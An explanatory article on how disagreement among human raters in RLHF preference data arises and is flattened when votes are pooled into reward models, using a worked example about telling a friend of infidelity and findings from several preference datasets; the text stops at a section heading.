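# Mismatched abstraction levels when aggregating feedback from many human raters

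## What raters are asked to judge and how their answers are combined

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, but doing this well does not make it helpful or safe to use. Chatbot developers therefore show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a scoring model to these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on people finding it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

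Raters, also called annotators, are often asked a very open question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, participants saw two answers side by side and selected the one they would prefer to receive. The instructions stressed overall preference. Problems start because a conscientious person could interpret that in several ways.

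### One question, three levels

Suppose a user writes that a friend's partner is cheating on her and asks whether to tell the friend. The chatbot produces two answers, one polished and one candid. The polished answer is four graceful paragraphs that open with sympathy, give reasons for telling and for staying silent, and end by advising the user to trust their instincts. It doesn't recommend either choice. The candid answer is three blunt sentences: "Tell her soon, and in private. She would want to know. If you keep quiet, you are helping him lie."

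Three raters compare the two answers. The tone rater judges at the **surface level**, which covers wording, length, format and tone. She picks the polished answer because it reads well and sounds kind. The harm rater judges at the **consequence level**, by what is likely to happen if someone relies on the answer. He also picks the polished answer, because he thinks the candid one will lead the user to make an accusation that might be wrong and might end the friendship. The honesty rater judges at the **value level**, by which principle each answer honours or violates. She picks the candid answer because she finds it honest with the user and it urges the user to be honest with the friend, while she finds the polished one evasive.

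The developers have two votes for the polished answer and one for the candid answer. If they pool those votes as though all three people had answered the same question, the result is a **level mismatch**. The raters did nothing wrong, because asking which answer they would "prefer to receive" permits all three readings. It also leaves open whether the friend, who will never see the chat, should count.

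### From votes to a trained model

A **preference comparison** is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Raters often give more detailed judgments. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows interfaces that range from a thumbs up or down to an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. He adds that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

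When several people rate the same pair, developers may also filter the ratings before combining them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Most pairs went to three to five raters, who scored them from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three closest scores for each pair and averaged them. It threw out the 10% of pairs on which even those three scores lay more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. For example, it would have thrown out the friend question if our three raters had scored it −2, −1 and 3. Agreement between raters, on a statistic where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise was inevitable because the team had removed the pairs people disagreed about.

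The pairs that survive go to fit a **reward model**, which gives each answer a single score. The link between scores and votes is nearly always the **Bradley–Terry model**, a formula from 1952. Write r(polished) and r(candid) for the two scores. Then

P(a rater prefers polished) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(polished) − r(candid))))

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.5. The gap is 0.7, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.497), or about 0.67, so we would expect about two in three raters to prefer the polished answer. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.5 would give the same prediction.

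Training works in reverse, inferring scores from votes. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the current scores assign to it, and training looks for the scores with the smallest total penalty. With two votes for the polished answer and one against, the average penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.64 if the polished answer leads by 0.7, and 0.79 if it leads by 2. The best gap is about 0.7, where the predicted probabilities match the two-to-one split.

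In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), an answer's new probability is ideally proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β is how hard the developers push for high scores. With β at 1, a score gap of 0.7 doubles the odds of the polished answer relative to the candid one. With β at 5, it multiplies them by about 33. So a modest majority among raters can become nearly a fixed habit in the chatbot. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but start from the same comparisons.

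No step in this chain records the question a rater had in mind. Halpern and colleagues write that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Lambert points out that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with any influence the interface had on the rater.

The research literature also doesn't usually specify what the number represents. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The team added the question of whether a paper defined values only after a first reading, because so few papers did. If a preference is a value, then the tone rater and the honesty rater have both reported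 values, and there is no mismatch to notice.

### Other ways to get the same split

A two-to-one vote is weak evidence of why the raters disagreed. Clear disagreement is common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found it in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang's team built on. At least three ordinary causes other than level mismatch could explain it.

Raters can judge at the same level but hold different values. A second value-level rater might put the user's autonomy above candour, and so prefer the answer that leaves the decision with the user. She and the honesty rater would be answering the same question differently. Raters can also share a level and a set of values but hold different factual beliefs. Another consequence-level rater might expect the friend to be grateful and leave a bad relationship, while the harm rater expects her to side with her partner.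 Good evidence about how such disclosures turn out could, at least in principle, resolve their disagreement. Some raters are also careless, and skim the answers or click whichever is on the left.

One way to distinguish level mismatch from a real conflict over values or facts is to ask every rater the same narrower question. The tone rater and the honesty rater may well both name the candid answer when asked which is more honest, and both may name the polished one when asked which reads better. In a pure case of level mismatch, the raters agree on every narrower question but still split on the broad one. If they have a real conflict over values or facts, they still disagree when the question is narrowed.

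Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the general problem using a concept from psychological testing. A question has **measurement invariance** if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They do not discuss levels, but a level mismatch is one way in which invariance can fail. Their three readings do not match the three above neatly, although "actionable" leans towards consequences and "supportive" could be about tone or effects.

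Their argument implies that the remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. If raters differ in their values, it may make sense to train a model that adapts to different people, but if they understood the question differently, the question needs to be fixed. Repeating questions can expose careless raters, who tend to contradict themselves. But a rater who judges honesty will pick the candid answer every time, and one who judges tone will always pick the polished one, so both will look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that consistency checks cannot reveal this kind of divergence. They point instead to statistical tests of whether an item works differently in different groups, and to cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks people how they understood the question.

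Choosing what to judge can itself express a value, a difficulty that no definition quite removes. One tone rater may never have thought about honesty, while another may have noticed that the polished answer was evasive and decided that kindness mattered more. Their ratings look identical in the data, but only the first answered a different question from the honesty rater. The second weighed the same things differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a word like "helpfulness" contains implicit trade-offs, which annotators weigh according to their values.

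### An older finding about disagreement

Judgement researchers encountered this problem well before people were rating chatbots. One traditional view held that experts disagreed because some were incompetent or were biased by ideology or private interest. From the 1960s, another line of research held that conflict could be purely cognitive, since two people with no opposed interests may reach different verdicts because they understand the task differently. Mumpower and Stewart's 1996 work on expert disagreement belongs to this second tradition.

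*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the finding to people who rate AI answers. Citing Mumpower and Stewart, the paper says that even qualified annotators disagree because of systematic differences in how they define problems, interpret evidence, and apply values and decision strategies. That list fits the friend question rather well, though the paper does not make the comparison. Raters who define the problem differently produce a level mismatch. Differences in interpreting evidence correspond to the dispute over how the friend will react, and differences in applying values correspond to the dispute between candour and autonomy.

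The claim about people rests on the older research. Li and colleagues did not test it on human raters. They trained AI judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer, using labels generated by another AI model playing randomly chosen personas. Their method would preserve the split on the friend question, as roughly 67 to 33, but would not show why people split.

### Levels and criteria

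A **criterion** is one named quality that raters score, such as accuracy or concision. A level is broader and can include several criteria. Length and format belong to the surface level, harm to the user and harm to the friend to the consequence level, and honesty and autonomy to the value level. Two raters can therefore use different criteria while judging at the same level.

A list of criteria also needs a **trade-off rule**, a statement of how to decide when the criteria favour different answers. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example in which a student asks how to get to campus. One reply names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Each passes two of the four criteria. The first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria get more weight, and loses by the same margin if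 the other two do. Some guidelines include a trade-off rule. Wang and colleagues told their raters to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, a list that leaves out what might happen to the friend.

Raters can also disagree on a criterion even when they have all been given its name. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 answer pairs with four raters for each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), every rater recorded separate preferences on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as an overall choice. Pan and colleagues predicted each rater's overall choice with a strict rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With the rater's own criterion scores, the prediction was the opposite of the rater's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. With the average of the other raters' scores for the same pair, it was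 the opposite in 28.8%. The first figure is low partly because the rule makes no prediction when the criteria conflict. The second means that people's scores on the named criteria differ enough to reverse many verdicts, though it cannot show whether they interpret "helpfulness" differently or interpret it the same way but disagree about how helpful an answer is.

### How far to trust the three levels

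The three levels are a working classification, and real raters mix them. Market researchers have long used a similar scheme for how people think about products. In an interview technique called laddering, they keep asking customers why something matters, moving from a product's attributes to their consequences and then to the customer's values. For example, a light bicycle takes less effort to ride, and riding it makes the owner feel fit. A rater could similarly prefer gentle wording because blunt wording would hurt a frightened user, and care about that because one ought to be kind. She would then have judged at all three levels, and classifying her judgment under tone because she mentioned tone first would be a bit arbitrary.

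Some criteria also do not clearly belong to one level of abstraction. Accuracy can be a feature of the text that a rater checks with a search engine, a predictor of what will happen to someone who relies on the text, or a matter of honesty. Studies that report on accuracy therefore have to be classified case by case.

No study seems to have recorded raters' levels directly by asking them, for each comparison, whether they had judged the surface, the consequences or the values. The closest evidence is the reasons raters write for their choices. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) scored each answer on five scales and then justified their ranking in a sentence or two. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Raters explained their choice in their own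 words for 44% of the comparisons. One of them liked an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". "Measured" might describe the tone of the advice or its likely effect on a worried parent, and the remark about children might be a point of fact or of respect. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that, for some kinds of writing, the criteria people can articulate miss part of what drives their choices. A rater's stated reason is therefore evidence of the level at which she judged, but it may cover only the part of her preference that she could explain.

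## What preference datasets reveal about raters' reasons

Most preference datasets record which answer a rater chose but not why, so researchers have to infer the reasons. Some read the pairs of answers that raters disagreed on and look for a likely cause. Others compare raters' scores, track which words raters read, or search for rules that would reproduce the votes.

### Ten causes of disagreement

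*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed list of causes of rater disagreement. It covers MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose publishers had previously released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers, chose the better one or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. The paper treats a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

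A pair counted as divided if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Overall agreement was low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 on a scale where 0 is chance.

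To find out why, the team read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, marking every cause that seemed to apply. They agreed only moderately (about 0.59 on the same kind of scale). The team inferred the causes from how the two answers differed and did not ask the raters.

The table lists the ten causes and how often each appeared. The last column is an attempt to sort the causes by the level at which a rater would most naturally notice them. It is not from the paper, which does not discuss levels of judgement.

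| Cause | What differs between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% | Surface |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Surface |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of a poem, story or similar | 14% | 22% | Surface |
| Complexity | How much the reader must already know | 10% | 10% | Surface or consequence |
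| Task underspecification | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% | None |
| Safety | A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Consequence or value |
| Capabilities | A refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% | Consequence or value |
| Comply vs. refuse | One answer helps, the other declines | 5% | 4% | Consequence or value |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of declining | 20% | 0% | Any |
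| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% | Any |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes. The four refusal categories also seem to overlap, with two describing why a model refused and two describing what the raters had to compare.

Surface causes are the most common in both datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems about the level at which raters judge. One MultiPref comparison has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A rater might choose the longer one because she likes detail, which is a surface judgement, or because she thinks it would help the buyer decide, which is a judgement about consequences. The cause is labelled "verbosity" in both cases. Two raters who simply prefer different lengths are judging at the same level, so there is no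 mismatch between them.

Disagreements caused by task underspecification don't fit the scheme. When a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other started acting as one. Raters who disagreed about which answer was better had interpreted the request differently, which they could have done at any level of abstraction.

The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Safety accounted for 16% of disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, and MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built around harmful requests. A dataset of recipes and coding questions will contain few disagreements about values, whatever its raters care about.

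The team concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors, since factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of cases. This is plausible, but the method is probably biased towards that conclusion. Almost any two answers differ somewhat in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if the rater chose more or less at random.

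Some raters pick a winner even when they have little basis for choosing. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. More than 1,000 of the prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers to many of these were nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time.

The same study has better evidence that style matters to people who are paying attention. It used two AI models to grade responses to maths questions with a definite answer, and kept the 2,143 questions on which the graders agreed. When only one response was correct, it won 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, so something other than correctness must have decided those votes. An AI model labelled the responses' style, and 50% of the winners were concise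 while 48% elaborated beyond the minimum. Voters apparently wanted opposite things, which fits with verbosity being the most frequent cause in the table.

### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that had learned which pairs raters disagree on would give similar scores to the two answers in those pairs. *Diverging Preferences* looked for this by training reward models on each dataset, starting from a small open language model, and testing them on 500 held-out pairs.

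A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where raters held strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The model therefore scored strong disagreements more like clear wins than like ties.

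The team also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify pairs that strongly divided raters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the following models did slightly worse than guessing. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every individual rating scored 0.438 and 0.489. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Models that output a range of possible scores did better.

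Majority votes hide disagreement because a three-to-one split and a unanimous choice produce the same label. Training on every rating did not help, probably because a reward model has to predict votes from the text. If detailed answers win more often than they lose across the dataset, the model will learn to score detail highly, even for prompts where detail annoys half the raters.

Language models acting as judges were similarly decisive. With a widely used judging prompt, an AI judge named a winner on 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of those where they were divided. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, so there it named a winner a little less often when people were divided.

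When human raters disagreed about whether a compliant answer or a refusal was better, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The team then examined the 50 prompts that one of their models rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Twenty-one of them raised the question of whether a chatbot ought to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time.

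### Different scores or different weights

Two raters comparing a candid answer with a polished one about whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating can disagree for different reasons. One may find the polished answer honest while the other finds it evasive. Or they may agree that the candid answer is more honest and the polished one gentler, but disagree about which quality matters more.

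MultiPref scores helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, which makes it possible to distinguish raters' reasons to some extent. Pan and colleagues predicted each rater's verdict with a strict rule that needs no weights because it involves no trade-offs between criteria.

Replacing a rater's own scores with her peers' average raised the number of contradicted verdicts from 16 (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). The verdicts and the rule stayed the same, so the increase must come from raters scoring the same answers differently.

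On a smaller set of 2,175 comparisons, replacing the average with one other rater's scores still gave a contradiction rate of 29.9%, compared with 0.55% for the rater's own scores, so averaging did not cause the contradictions. The pattern held for most raters. Using their own scores gave fewer errors for 73 of the 80 raters in the analysis and the same number for the other seven.

The 28.8% shows that raters often score differently, but it provides little evidence of how often they weight the criteria differently. The rule makes no prediction when the criteria conflict, which is when weights matter.

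Raters can agree on how two answers compare on each criterion and still disagree about which is better overall. In a sample of 700 pairs, Pan and colleagues found 73 where all four raters agreed, for each criterion, on which answer was ahead or that neither was. The criteria favoured different answers in 23 of these pairs, and in seven of those 23, raters chose opposite winners overall. In four of the seven, raters who had given identical scores, including for strength of preference, still disagreed about the winner. Raters never chose opposite winners on the other 50 pairs, where the criteria did not conflict.

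So people can agree on all the listed qualities and still reach opposite conclusions. Seven in 23 shouldn't be read as a general rate, because 23 pairs is a small sample and the team chose the 700 to include many conflicts.

The team also tried to learn each rater's weights from up to four earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. With these weights, they made predictions for 106 later verdicts that the simple rule could not predict. Of these predictions, 16 (15.1%) were wrong, compared with 0.7% of those that needed no weights. Perhaps four comparisons are too few, or raters weigh the criteria differently from one prompt to the next. They may also be responding to something the three criteria leave out.

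MultiPref has no criterion for wording, length or format, so the tone rater from the friend example could not record that the polished answer reads better. Suppose her scores for both answers match the honesty rater's, but she picks the polished one. In the data, this would look like a difference in how the two raters weigh the criteria, even though she based her choice on tone, which the form doesn't cover.

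She might also mark the polished answer as more helpful because she likes it. She and the honesty rater would then appear to disagree about helpfulness. A rater who picks a favourite first and chooses scores to match would contradict herself very rarely, so this habit could account for part of the 0.6%. A level mismatch could therefore appear as either different scores or different weights, and the audit can't show which raters were judging the surface.

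### Two groups of raters and one ranking

Disagreement about individual pairs may not matter for every use of the data. When ratings are used to rank models, much of the disagreement can cancel out.

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair of responses in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups, mainly on the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed, so that each group had a single verdict. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as verdicts, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs are probably easier to judge than most, since the two experts disagreed on about half of the whole dataset.

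Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha found the same thing in MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 cases that both had judged, but again ranked six models identically.

Rankings are more stable because a model's win rate is an average over many comparisons. If crowdworkers favor a model more than experts do on one pair and less on another, the differences offset each other. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, which was not enough to reorder them.

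Two neighbouring models swap places if the gap between them shrinks by more than its own size. Jha estimated that the change in a gap has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, or about 0.31 standard deviations, which gives them a 38% chance of swapping if the changes are normally distributed. When Jha resampled the pairs and ranked the models again, at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples.

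With more models in the same range, there are more gaps and each is smaller. The six models spanned about 20 points. Ten models spread evenly over that range would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have roughly a 19.5% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs were independent, the chance that none swapped would be 0.805 to the ninth power, or about 0.14. This agrees with Jha's estimate that a ten-model ranking would change with probability 0.86. For twenty models, the estimate is 0.9997.

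These are projections from six models, and nobody has observed them on a larger ranking. They assume that a change of raters affects each model independently. Models on real leaderboards are often closer together than this, which would make changes more likely.

Whether disagreements cancel out also depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose one chatbot is consistently polished and another consistently candid. Raters who judge tone would favour the polished one, while raters who judge honesty would favour the candid one. Collecting more pairs would make that difference clearer instead of averaging it away. Jha did not investigate what the experts and crowdworkers were responding to, so their matching rankings do not show that they judged at the same level.

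Reward models may benefit less from averaging, because they learn from individual pairs. Jha expects them to inherit the disagreement but did not test this. All three AI judges tested in the study agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Whether an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developers hired.

### What raters read

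A more direct way to study raters is to watch them read. Psychologists usually do this with eye tracking, which requires special equipment and laboratory visits. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking, which works online. They blurred the text so participants had to move the mouse over it to read. Earlier experiments found that this gives results comparable to eye tracking. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers, with each pair rated by three of the 300 participants.

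People went back to a section they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Many seemed to be confirming a choice they had mostly made. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially rejected ones. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one.

This could affect the level at which a rater judges. In the friend example, the polished answer opens with sympathy and only at the end tells the user to trust their instincts. A rater who stopped halfway could judge the tone but might not realise that the answer never makes a recommendation, so she would be judging the surface because she had seen nothing else.

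But the study gives this idea little support as a general explanation of disagreement. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. (Nobody reaches 100%, because readers barely pause on words like "the".) Raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, and they read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The team interprets this as indecision, so some of the disagreement probably comes from answers that were hard to choose between.

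The researchers also measured whether people had concentrated on the same words, using an index that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The average was 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed, a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both figures are low, so even people who make the same choice seem to concentrate on rather different parts of the text.

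After each choice, participants picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The link between these reasons and agreement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). It is also hard to tell from the reasons which level of abstraction a participant had in mind. "More concise" is about surface features and "less harmful" is most naturally about consequences, but "more helpful" could apply at almost any level.

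Reading time is similarly ambiguous. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one answer digressed to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. Mouse tracking showed that a participant spent a long time on that phrase and then chose that answer. They may have found it funny, or they may have been trying to work out whether it was true, but the tracking data doesn't show which.

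### Recovering reasons from the votes

Researchers can also look for reasons in the votes themselves. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting with people's choices and searching for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices.

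First, a language model reads each pair and the human choice, then generates principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the program counts how often the result matches the human choice. It then discards principles that rarely apply or do not help, and the best of the rest form the constitution.

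It is hard to test whether a constitution, or list of principles, captures people's preferences using ordinary preference data, because language models already agree with people much of the time without one. So the team reversed the human choices in a sample from the AlpacaEval dataset. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of a separate set of 65. In a larger test with 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore find a pattern that contradicts the model's default judgments, although the model still gets more than a third of the choices wrong.

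The team also searched for principles that might point to biases, and tested them on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. Where the principle was relevant, choosing an answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the human choices in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Choosing an overly long answer matched only 52% to 58%, little better than chance, but that principle was relevant to at least 80% of the pairs in every dataset.

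Those are surface principles. A principle that sounds closer to the value level, choosing the answer that puts neutrality above information, was less consistent. It matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena. PRISM concentrates on values and controversial topics, where people may have better reasons to want neutrality. But the two datasets also have different raters, so the effect of the topics can't be separated from the effect of the raters.

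*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines the inside of a reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers collected the texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. One feature responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and programming, and another to ethical themes, including privacy and respect. Both tended to be active in answers that people preferred. A single reward score can evidently draw on very different kinds of quality, but the features describe the model and do not show which raters cared about which qualities.

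Findeis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. A principle may match people's choices even if nobody used it, and several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. This makes it hard to tell which level of abstraction raters were using. "Choose the longer answer" is a surface principle, while "choose the answer that leaves the reader better informed" is about consequences. Longer answers usually contain more information, so both principles favor the same answer in most pairs. They can be distinguished only by pairs where they favor different answers, such as a long answer with little information and a short, informative one. The friend question is roughly such a pair, since the longer answer makes no recommendation.

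## What repeated and reworded ratings show

Most preference datasets record each rater's judgement of a pair only once. That judgement looks the same whether the rater held a firm opinion or made one up to finish the task. Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mainly by asking people the same question twice or again in different words.

### Answers without a settled opinion

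In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply his work to AI ratings, report that people's answers months apart were close to random on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a **non-attitude**.

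Other people have relevant views but only work out an answer when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people rarely have a complete ranking in mind and instead form a **constructed preference** from whatever considerations occur to them. This is why people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A constructed preference contains some information, because it depends on things the person cares about, but different wording might have produced a different answer.

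When measurement invariance fails, raters may have firm opinions but understand the question differently. If asked again, these raters should each repeat their own answer and continue to disagree with each other. Answers that reflect non-attitudes should instead change more or less at random, and those that reflect constructed preferences should change with the wording or context.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small repeat test on chatbot answers. Ten participants rejudged 75 pairs after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They kept their preference for 74% of the answers they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so random clicks on the five-point scale would have matched the earlier preference 40% of the time. The participants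 were judging answers to their own questions, which they presumably cared about more than a paid rater cares about a stranger's.

A single repeat can't show why people changed their minds. Ignoring ties, 68% of repeated judgements would match if every rater favoured one answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or if 36% of judgements were completely fixed and the rest were coin tosses.

### Identical answers, different scores

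Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

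By that standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9% overall. The gap may come from a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs in an appendix, which has an inconsistency rate of 54.9% and seems to be matched by prompt but not by answer. If so, many of those pairs are different answers to one prompt, which a careful rater should score differently. The 19.9% figure is probably safer, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind it had identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model.

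Those 44 cases are the clearest evidence in the paper. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One rater saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers coded each case for several features, including the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, then sorted the cases into four categories.

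| Category | What probably happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | The rater weighed competing considerations differently each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
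| Genuine but unsettled | The rater had a real view that was still forming | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a remark about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

The rater in the Kanye West case may have changed levels, although the paper doesn't discuss levels. The rater may have liked the answer's balanced tone one time and found the answer evasive, and so less than honest, the other time. If people do switch like this, levels can be mismatched within one person's ratings as well as between people.

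These categories are interpretations, because the researchers could not observe what raters were thinking. They acknowledge that a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but they sorted cases partly by content type, so this pattern partly reflects their method. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how often people score identical answers the same way.

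The PRISM repeats provide little evidence for Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that unreliable ratings are a particular problem for judgements about values. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, while 26 were generic exchanges or factual questions. Random scores for generic exchanges such as "Hello" waste money but are unlikely to teach a chatbot bad values.

### The same request in different words

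PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the team studied seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt should have seemed more harmful, for instance because it targeted younger children. The 35.7% inconsistency rate covers all seven pairs, so it includes raters who noticed real differences.

The three equivalent pairs measure sensitivity to wording better. Raters' two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. On the other four pairs, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

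The effect of rewording depended on the topic. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app to find its security flaws. But the average scores for the app questions were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the individual shifts cancelled out. Pooling the ratings would handle that kind of instability quite well.

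The third pair asked how to override safety controls in a nuclear reactor. For this pair, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, including one who gave 100 and 0. The averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Most of the shifts went in the same direction, so more raters would not have removed the gap between the averages.

The two reactor prompts may differ in more than wording. The higher-scoring one asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater thinking about consequences might find the second request less alarming because reactors are meant to produce power. The team accepts that someone could treat any difference in wording as meaningful, and that seven pairs are too few to generalise from.

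### Removing inconsistent raters

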